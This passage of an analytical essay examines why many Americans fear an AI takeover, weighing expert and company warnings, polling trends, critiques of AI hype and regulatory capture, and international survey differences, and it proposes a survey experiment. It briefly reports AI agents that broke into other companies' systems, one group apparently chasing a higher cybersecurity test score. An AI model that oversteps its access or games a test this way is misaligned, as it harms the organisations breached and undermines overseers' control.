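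Warnings from experts and companies can explain the fear only if people heard them before they became afraid and found them credible. This explanation doesn't require people to be confused about machines or secretly worried about something else. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people often believe someone they distrust who admits something damaging. A buyer who distrusts a used-car dealer would probably still believe him if he said the brakes were bad. The companies' warnings may be believed for the same reason, but that depends largely on whether the warnings really damage the companies, and some critics think they are closer to advertising.

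### Three years of warnings

The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed it. In March 2023, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

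In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of powerful AI and how people might defeat them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei disliked the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, which he thought was often exaggerated and sounded like religion or science fiction. But he thought the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities ignored many of the threats. He wrote that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

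In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said a recent break-in by his company's agents was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The break-in led OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

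On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Days later a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Amodei published another essay that week that called on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

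The break-ins were actual events, which makes them a different kind of evidence from opinions. In the September poll by CBS News, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The agents in the break-ins hadn't tried to take over anything, though. Axios describes one group as trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, so they were more like the agent that ran to the wrong place for its coin than like Skynet. Most people know about the break-ins only because the companies reported them, so even this evidence depends partly on trusting the companies.

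### The Politico poll

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of the resignation. Nearly two-thirds (63 percent) saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17 percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore. The remaining 15 percent or so presumably weren't sure. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

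Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. The two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. Among all adults, 48 percent said AI was already good enough and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. The two groups of voters differed more on this question, with Harris voters preferring a pause by 58 percent to 28 and Trump voters by 44 to 40.

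The poll also asked about the motives of AI leaders who say that the technology could kill everyone. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed it, and 26 percent thought they were marketing their products as powerful or important. Quinnipiac's poll found that 74 percent of adults distrust AI leaders. If both figures hold, roughly a quarter or more of adults must distrust the leaders but think this warning is sincere.

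Josh Marshall, who edits Talking Points Memo, cautioned in *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* against assuming that majority opinion is a good guide to reality on this subject. He took the result as a measure of how negatively people feel about AI. The answers are also hard to turn into probabilities, because one person could reasonably call a 2 percent chance of extinction a moderate risk, given the stakes, while another could call it very small.

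### Whether fear rose after the warnings

The Politico poll and the earlier polls used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the warnings frightened people. In October 2025, a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults found that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles reports. In the poll that Jain reported, taken the following May and June, 27 percent of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. In the Politico poll that September, 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk. The different questions probably explain these results better than a halving of fear by the spring and a more than doubling by the autumn.

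Pollsters can show a trend only by asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI are rare. Three pollsters have collected some. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI could end the human race, Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, and Quinnipiac University Poll has asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

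| Answer | Earlier | Later | Warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) | Extinction statement |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) | Open letter and extinction statement |
| AI will do more harm than good | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Amodei's January essay |
| AI will do more harm than good | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Employees' statement, resignation and calls for a slowdown |

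The question about the end of the human race comes closest to measuring fear of takeover, and concern didn't rise after the extinction statement. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, 18 percent were very concerned, compared with 19 percent in April. The open letter had appeared less than two weeks before the April poll and may have raised that figure, but if so, the effect didn't last. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported that just 36 percent of 1,110 adults were concerned by the end of 2024. YouGov then found that concern rose between March and June 2025, a year before employees signed their statement.

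The Quinnipiac figures also fit the explanation poorly. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by eleven points before the eventful summer of 2026 and hardly changed during it. Semafor reports a similar rise in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, also before September. In May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent who told AP-NORC the same after the September warnings. Those two figures come from different pollsters, so they can't show that worry declined.

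These questions are about AI in general, though. Someone might become much more afraid for humanity in September while still expecting AI to be a nuisance in their own life. YouGov surveyed Americans from 18 to 21 September and described their concerns as rising quickly. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain too.

Politics may also have affected who became worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals since 2023 but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives, although both groups could hear the same warnings. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among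 Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. The overall figure barely changed from 46 percent.

People may decide which warnings to believe partly based on what their own party's politicians say. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown, which may have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats. If so, warnings could still affect public opinion, but more by giving the parties something to disagree about than by providing evidence about AI.

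Timing can rule out some causes. For example, the September warnings can't have caused a rise that ended in March. Timing is much less useful for proving a cause, because the resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the news coverage of both came at the same time in September, only weeks after the break-ins. A pollster interviewing people that week could better isolate the resignation's effect by comparing people who answered on 6 and 7 September with those who answered on 9 and 10 September, since little else would have changed between those dates.

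Interviewing the same people twice would also help. Suppose concern rose by six points among people who had heard about the resignation and by four among people who hadn't. Hearing about it could explain about two of the six points, and possibly fewer, since people who follow AI news closely may also react differently to other news.

### What happens when people hear the argument

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a warning more directly. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that chatbots may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

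Before and after the event, audience members chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change.

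| How much people had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, as expected if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before. The fall among the ten self-described experts is very weak evidence, because only two of them changed their minds.

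The people at the Harvard talk had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and they arrived unusually worried. Before the talk, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of US voters in a July 2023 poll. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent, though that survey didn't tell researchers to assume that nobody would intervene. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that self-selection probably affected their results, and that people who have just heard such a talk may feel some pressure to give a higher number. The study had no comparison group and can't show whether anyone was still more worried a month later. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

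One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings cause the fear. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the danger gave much the same estimates as people who had read little. If exposure to the arguments were the main cause of worry, the well-read group should have given higher estimates. But a newcomer who attends a lecture on this subject has probably been worrying about it already, so the audience may have included few newcomers who weren't already worried. In the general population, MarketingProfs found the expected pattern, with 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36 percent overall.

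Randomized experiments avoid the problem of self-selection. In surveys of several thousand people, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading short news headlines about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe. Headlines contain hardly any argument, so people apparently respond to being told of a danger even without being given reasons. Bingaman and colleagues found a weaker effect using pictures of film villains. Together with the Harvard study, these experiments are fair evidence that warnings can frighten people. We can infer little from them about how much of the existing fear comes from warnings, because outside an experiment people also hear from those who think the warnings are nonsense.

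### Whether companies gain from the fear

Some critics agree that warnings spread the fear, and object to them for that reason. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. For example, a company might advertise that its app can control what users think, and a critic might warn about this power without checking whether the app works. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument about AI. They argue that people who promise a paradise built by superintelligence and people who predict extinction by it share an unproven assumption that companies are on their way to building superintelligence.

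O'Sullivan goes further and says the talk of superintelligence is about profit. He points out that its "loudest prophets" are building the systems they warn about. He argues that if a company is making humanity's last invention, investors may stop asking when it will earn money, and the public may accept that only its current leaders are responsible enough to be in charge. He calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "theatre". Quartz described Amodei's January warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". An opinion article in Common Dreams makes a similar charge about the agents that broke into other companies' systems. It says "a rogue agent doubles as a press release" for firms hoping to sell shares at valuations near a trillion dollars.

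Some of the warnings sound like advertisements. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. To show how fast AI is moving, he writes that models which could hardly program at all four years ago now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, a claim that could also be used to sell the models.

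Vinsel's point concerns what critics repeat, and it holds whether or not executives are sincere. The claim that companies spread fear on purpose for gain is stronger, and it makes predictions:

1. People who sell AI should warn about it more than people who don't.
2. Executives should avoid asking for limits that would cost them money.
3. Warnings should cluster around share sales and fund-raising.
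4. Executives should be less worried in private than they are in public.

Many people who don't sell AI have warned about it. Turing, Good and Wiener did so before there was an AI industry, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea back to the 1950s and 1960s. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a university professor. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent, which is a high chance of losing everything. People outside the companies may still have something to gain. Soares runs an institute that depends on concern about AI and has a book that warnings help sell, though those warnings don't lead anyone to buy a chatbot.

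AI companies and their employees have a mixed record of supporting limits that would hurt their business. In 2024, a year after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the most expensive AI models, saying such rules should come from the federal government. In their July 2026 statement, the employees asked only for tools to slow development "if" that became necessary, which did not commit anyone to slowing down. Amodei went further in September by calling for a slowdown. A slowdown would hurt his company, which was growing quickly, but calling for one does the company little harm if it never happens. OpenAI's decision to pause its own training after the break-in is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up something immediately.

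The timing of share sales is weak evidence for the claim, because AI companies raise money so often that some coincidences are almost certain. For example, on the day it reported the Politico poll, The Express Tribune also carried a story about OpenAI seeking an enormous new round of funding. Suppose three companies each raise money in four months of the year, chosen at random. In any given month, the chance that at least one of them is raising money is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. Most warnings would then fall near a sale even if the two were unconnected. A company preparing to sell shares to the public also has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, whether or not disclosure makes its product look impressive.

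There is less evidence about what executives think in private. Some comes from the researcher who left Anthropic in September. Landymore quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", even though he was attacking the company and had every reason to say that its leaders were faking. Altman was also writing about the danger in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. O'Sullivan's best evidence that the concern is insincere is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and the directors lost. That suggests concern about safety gives way when it conflicts with money or loyalty, but sincere concern can give way too.

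If the warnings are advertising, they haven't won over the public. Nearly half of adults want a pause, and very few trust the people issuing the warnings. The intended audience may instead be investors, who might take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to show investors two versions of a company's prospectus, one with a warning about extinction and one without, and ask what they would pay for the shares.

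A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence without making it evidence of safety. Imagine a listener who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is serious. Executives would warn 80 percent of the time if it were serious, and 40 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings help them raise money. After hearing one, the listener should put the chance at

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33 percent.

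If a retired scientist would raise a false alarm only 10 percent of the time, the listener's estimate that the danger is real rises from 20 percent to 67 percent by the same calculation. If executives would warn just as often whether or not the danger was real, their warning would leave the estimate at 20 percent. So a listener who suspects that executives' warnings are marketing has good reason to give them less weight and to look for scientists who have nothing to gain.

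### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks thinks frightening talk helps companies get regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford to comply with, whereas O'Sullivan thinks it helps them escape serious regulation. Both could be true of different companies, but one company couldn't easily use the same warning for both purposes.

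O'Sullivan complains that a US executive order on AI favoured speculative dangers over present ones, because it put its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models. Those developers had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. This example somewhat weakens his argument, since the order regulated the same companies whose talk of catastrophe was supposed to keep regulators away.

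Sacks's charge is harder to test, because a sincere executive and a scheming one would ask for similar things. Axios describes the AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does best if it keeps going while its rivals slow down, and worst if it slows down alone. They might all prefer a general slowdown to a race, but none can cause one by itself, so an executive who really feared a catastrophe would ask for rules that bind everyone. A cartel would also ask for such rules, because companies that agree to produce less to keep prices high need someone to punish any member that breaks the agreement.

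Whether a safety rule would protect large AI companies from competition depends on its details. An audit that costs $20 million would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion a year, but 40 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 million. Requiring the audit of every developer would therefore protect large companies from small competitors, whatever the executives who supported it believed about extinction. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would exempt most start-ups. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown among the top American AI companies, which would help smaller rivals catch up unless they had to slow down too.

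Sacks's argument also explains more about the companies than about the public. Majorities of both parties want strict regulation of AI, according to Rutgers, and many of those people distrust the firms that would supposedly benefit. Even if Anthropic did hope to profit from their fear, that would not show that Anthropic caused it.

### The charge that campaigners pay for the fear

O'Sullivan also criticizes people outside the companies. He writes that thinking about superintelligence has spread because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power". He means effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and sometimes conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe is the top priority. Wealthy supporters have paid for research on AI safety, and people connected with the movement have joined universities, AI companies and government bodies. O'Sullivan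 grants that some of this work clarified questions of control and long-term risk.

This influence is real, and campaigners publish material designed to help their cause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes it easy to agree, because a lack of proper safeguards already implies danger.

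However, polls that campaigners didn't pay for have found similar levels of fear, which suggests that campaigners' money didn't produce most of it. The July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of voters agreed with the extinction statement was done for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In 2026, Quinnipiac University found a similar share concerned about human survival, and Politico's figure was only a little lower. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

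Concern about the end of the human race was lower at the end of 2024 than in the spring of 2023, even though campaigning continued after the extinction statement. If campaigning were driving the fear, it should also have grown while the campaigners were busiest. Funded groups may have kept concern from falling further, and they probably helped the idea reach journalists and officials sooner. They also had to compete with companies that had much larger budgets and were promoting AI to the same public.

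Money can affect which dangers people hear about without affecting whether the dangers exist. If a foundation pays astronomers to look for asteroids, more people will hear about asteroids, and the astronomers will have a financial interest in finding some. The sensible response is to check their observations. For AI, that means checking the arguments and experiments of both the researchers whom effective altruists fund and the company researchers who say the risks are under control.

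## Comparing the explanations

All six explanations could account for why many people fear an AI takeover. They differ more in their predictions about who will be most afraid, where and when.

| Explanation | Who should be most afraid | Where fear should be highest | When it should rise | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an evil mind | People who see minds in machines | Where humanlike machines are common | When machines talk and act more like people | Learning that a system has no feelings or ambitions |
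| Fiction | People who know stories of machine revolt | Where most robot stories are hostile | After popular films about dangerous AI | Friendlier stories, or experience of real AI |
| Companies | People who distrust big business | Where AI companies are powerful and rules are weak | After corporate scandals | Strict rules or public ownership |
| Governments | People who distrust their rulers | Where governments are repressive or unpopular | When a party they oppose takes power | Legal limits on official use of AI |
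| Loss of work and standing | People whose jobs AI can do | Where AI can do many jobs and safety nets are weak | When layoffs spread | Secure incomes, and roles that still need people |
| Warnings | People who hear the warnings and believe them | Where the media cover them most | After prominent warnings | Reassurance from the same experts |

International surveys can test these predictions only roughly, because most ask about AI in general. Wording is also a problem. Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question clear in one country may confuse people in another.

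### Rich countries and English-speaking countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup surveyed. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Canada, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. People who use AI often tend to worry less, yet worry is high in wealthy countries where many people use it daily, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

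Daily AI users can be less worried than non-users within each country, even if the countries with more users are more worried overall. Suppose 60 percent of people in a rich country use AI daily, and 40 percent of these users and 60 percent of everyone else are worried. Overall, 48 percent of the country is worried. In a poorer country, 20 percent use AI daily, and 20 percent of users and 40 percent of everyone else are worried, which makes 36 percent overall. In this invented case, something about living in the rich country raises the share of people who are worried by 20 percentage points among both users and non-users.

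Other surveys show a similar pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found more nervousness in Europe and North America and more excitement in Asia and Latin America. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, many of whom said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" made them anxious. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society and Nigerians were the most positive, but that ranking doesn't measure fear of AI taking control.

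Wealth can't fully explain the worry, because rich countries differ in how they view AI. In an August 2025 YouGov survey of nine Western countries, 25 to 28 percent of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42 percent in Denmark and 49 percent in Spain.

The warnings explanation fits this difference fairly well, since many of the best-known warnings came from people at American companies, writing in English. Fiction fits less well, because Danes and Spaniards also watch Hollywood films. Britain and Canada have public health care and are about as negative as the United States, so although weak safety nets might explain American pessimism, they don't easily explain the wider pattern. In the four English-speaking countries, 33 to 36 percent of people were worried about their future careers, compared with 21 to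 28 percent in the other five. But Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that American workers were less likely than people elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally.

People can also view AI negatively without expecting it to destroy humanity. When YouGov asked people in the nine countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9 to 16 percent in each country chose robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent chose nuclear war.

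The evidence on trust in government is mixed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The share in Singapore was 81 percent, and people in Southeast Asia were also among the most optimistic about AI. Fear of the state would produce this pattern, but so would fear of companies, because people have more reason to fear companies if they don't expect their government to restrain them. India fits neither explanation well. It had the highest trust in a Pew survey of 25 countries, at 89 percent, according to IT-Online, yet Indians were among the most fearful people in a study of AI at work.

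### Fears in 20 countries, and the case of Japan

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, surveyed 500 people in each country. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. Average fear did not correlate significantly with national income, religiosity or a country's progress in AI. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

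Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job needs. Participants rated how much a good judge or doctor should have each of eight qualities, including warmth, fairness and sincerity, and then how far AI could ever have them. Fear was about one point lower for each quality on which AI matched what the job needed. This is nearly the reverse of the evil-mind explanation, because people were more afraid of a machine that seemed less like a good person. But fear that an AI judge would be cold and unfair is very different from fear of a takeover.

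The match between AI and the job explained about 40 percent of the variation in countries' average fears, but only 0.4 percent of the variation in individuals' answers. Averaging 500 people's answers removes most of their personal differences. A factor can therefore account for much of the difference in average fear between countries such as Japan and India, but almost none of the difference between people within the same country.

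Japan's low score seems to support the popular claim that fiction made the country friendlier to robots. In this account, Americans grew up with the Terminator, while Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a robot who protects people, and Doraemon, a robot cat who looks after a schoolboy. Dong and colleagues mention different traditions of portraying AI as one possible source of national differences, but they didn't test this.

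The claim has several problems. China and Turkey scored about as low as Japan, though neither is famous for friendly robots. India was one of the three most fearful countries, even though *Doraemon* is very popular on television there. Japanese fiction also includes robot revolts, such as the one Osamu Tezuka drew in his 1949 comic *Metropolis* before he created Astro Boy. Biały and colleagues also cite a study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children or provide personal care, which is roughly the role Doraemon plays.

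Japan's ageing workforce may also help explain its calm, since a robot there may fill a job that nobody is available to do. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60 percent of Japanese respondents expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. Friendly robot stories may also have succeeded in Japan because people there already liked robots, rather than causing them to like robots.

### Gender, age, party and use

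Women tend to be more worried about AI than men. According to Social Europe, the pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries and found that men were more positive about AI in every one. Social Europe suggests that women may be more negative because they are the main victims of deepfakes and AI-fuelled harassment. If so, part of their concern is about abuse by ordinary individuals, which none of the six explanations covers.

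In the 25-country Pew survey, men, young adults and people with more education had generally heard more about AI but were generally less concerned about it. This doesn't fit well with the warnings explanation, which predicts more fear among people who have heard more. However, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than others about the end of the human race. Knowing more about AI may make people more positive about it in general but more worried about extinction.

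The work explanation does not easily account for retired people, who have no job to lose but are still among the more concerned. It better fits recent changes among young adults, many of whom have a whole career ahead in which AI could replace them. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows their excitement falling as their worry rises.

Party differences have changed too quickly to reflect fixed personality traits. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) lists conservatives among the groups that earlier research found more apprehensive, but by September 2026 YouGov found Democrats the most worried and Republicans the least, with independents in between. The pattern also varies by country. In Mandate's survey, as many as 57 percent of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and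 Spain were mostly positive or neutral. This suggests national politics matters more than being on the left or the right.

Frequent users of AI are less afraid of it, as the fiction explanation predicts if experience with real AI replaces impressions from films. Dreksler and colleagues also found that people who used generative AI more were less likely to think that AI with feelings would be especially dangerous to humanity. But Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the direction of cause is unknown, as it was in the Chapman survey. Surveys also disagree about which countries use AI most. Mandate found that 37 percent of Britons and 47 percent of Americans used a chatbot weekly, compared with 65 percent of Spaniards, which makes Gallup's paradox seem weaker.

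Studies that consider several predictors at once are more informative, because they can show whether age, for example, still matters among people with similar experience of AI. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 about eight possible outcomes of AI. The main factors they identified were experience with tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, a preference for caution over unrestricted innovation, and gender. They defined trust in science as believing that science can overcome almost any problem, rather than that it replaces old problems with new ones. These results suggest a cause missing from the table, a general attitude to new technology that isn't specific to AI.

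*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) included more of the suspected causes, measuring trust in AI companies and in government while controlling for gender, politics and exposure to AI and news about it. But it used these factors and perceived risk to predict support for slowing or banning AI, rather than to explain perceived risk. Neither study measured all six suspected causes together with fear of a takeover.

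### Why surveys can't settle it

The suspected causes tend to occur together. The United States has the largest AI companies, many of the people issuing warnings, Hollywood, a weak safety net and low trust in government. If Americans are more afraid than Danes, any of these could be the reason.

The same is true of changes over time. Ipsos found that attitudes around the world shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and have moved little since. As with the jump in American concern in 2023, chatbots and prominent warnings arrived together, and chatbots were also a new threat to office jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. AI companies issued many more warnings over the same year.

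Statistical controls help less when causes are closely related. Suppose distrust of companies and distrust of government have a correlation of 0.9. The uncertainty about each one's separate effect would then be about 2.3 times as large as if they were unrelated (1/√(1 − 0.9²)), and researchers would need about five times as many respondents for the same precision. Pollsters can interview more people, but studies that compare countries are limited to about 200 of them.

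Asking people why they are afraid wouldn't solve this, because people often don't know. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but no one gave its position as a reason. Someone may likewise blame Sam Altman for a fear of AI that came from a film she has forgotten, or blame a film for a fear that came from Altman.

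*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* raises the further problem that averages can hide distinct groups. If distrust of companies caused all the fear in one half of the population and job loss caused all of it in the other half, a survey of everyone would find that fear correlated moderately with each. Researchers might conclude that the typical person fears AI for both reasons, even though no one does.

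### An experiment that could separate them

Randomly assigning people to read different versions of a text would avoid much of this, because each group would have about the same share of film fans, truck drivers and people who distrust the government.

Parts of such an experiment already exist. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to compare proposals for AI regulation that differed in purpose, in whether governments or companies were responsible, and in whether the rules were national or international. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used scenarios about welfare, taxes and bail to test how learning about the risks of relying on AI affects people's sense of control. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had people read about a man who hacked a bank after talking to an AI that wanted money for its own political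 campaign. In one version the AI told him to hack the bank, and in another it told him only to make money quickly.

A study of takeover fear could describe an AI system that runs a country's electricity, hospitals and payments and has replaced the people who used to run them. The scenarios would vary at random in two ways:

- A company, the government, an independent public body or no one controls the system. In the last case, the organization that built it has closed and left written instructions behind.
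- The system either always follows its instructions or sometimes ignores them and resists correction.

These make eight scenarios. Respondents would rate, from 0 to 100, how afraid they would be of living with each system. If 2,000 people each rated four scenarios, every scenario would get 1,000 ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the researchers could reliably detect a five-point gap.

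The scores below are invented. In each pair, the first number is for a system that obeys and the second for one that doesn't.

| What people mainly fear | Company | Government | Public body | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 70 / 75 | 35 / 40 | 30 / 35 | 30 / 35 |
| Governments | 35 / 40 | 70 / 75 | 40 / 45 | 30 / 35 |
| Loss of work and standing | 60 / 65 | 60 / 65 | 60 / 65 | 60 / 65 |
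| AI itself (evil mind, fiction or warnings) | 25 / 75 | 25 / 75 | 25 / 75 | 25 / 75 |

People who mainly fear companies would fear a company's obedient AI almost as much as its disobedient one. People who fear AI itself would care a great deal about whether it obeys and very little about who owns it. People who fear losing their work would fear every version, because each one replaces workers. Real results would probably be a mixture, such as 55 for a company's obedient AI and 85 for its disobedient one, compared with 35 and 75 for a public body's.

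The evil-mind, fiction and warnings explanations share a row because all three predict fear of a machine that disobeys. Separating them would require another randomly assigned detail. Some respondents could read that the disobedient system has no feelings or ambitions. If they had been imagining an evil mind, their fear might fall from 75 to 45, but if they were relying on expert warnings, it might fall only to 70. Others could read that independent researchers who usually warn about AI had examined this system and thought it harmless. That should reduce fear more among people relying on warnings than among those imagining an evil mind. To test the fiction explanation, the system could operate through either unarmed humanlike robots or ordinary computers. The robots shouldn't make much difference unless people are thinking of films. To test the work explanation, another version could promise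 an equally good job to everyone who was replaced.

The results could mislead if respondents don't believe that an AI described as obedient will obey. Suppose their fear depends only on whether an AI obeys, and they rate it 75 for a disobedient AI and 25 for an obedient one. If they think a company's AI has a 40 percent chance of disobeying, their fear of it will be 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 75, or 45. If they think the chance is only 10 percent for a public body's AI, their fear of it will be 30. The 15-point gap would look like fear of companies in general, although these respondents fear only that companies will build AI carelessly. The researchers should therefore also ask respondents how likely each system is to disobey.

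The experiment would reveal more about what people fear than about how they came to fear it. A disobedient machine that runs the hospitals might alarm almost anyone, even people who had never worried about AI. To connect the results to the fear that pollsters have measured, the researchers could ask the participants Quinnipiac's question about human survival a month before the experiment. Suppose the people who had said they were very concerned rated disobedient systems 50 points above obedient ones, the unconcerned rated them only 20 points higher, and both groups reacted in the same way to who was in control. Concern about survival would then be mainly about machines. If the very concerned differed from the others mostly in their greater fear of a company's obedient AI, Ted Chiang's explanation would be closer to the truth.

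## How each explanation changes the debate on catastrophic risk

If an experiment showed that most people got their fear of an AI takeover from films, opponents of AI regulation would probably cite it as a reason to worry less. If it showed that people mainly fear AI companies, others would cite it as a reason to break the companies up. The experiment alone could not justify either conclusion.

### What a debunking argument can show

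The case for relaxing is a debunking argument, which judges a belief by its origin:

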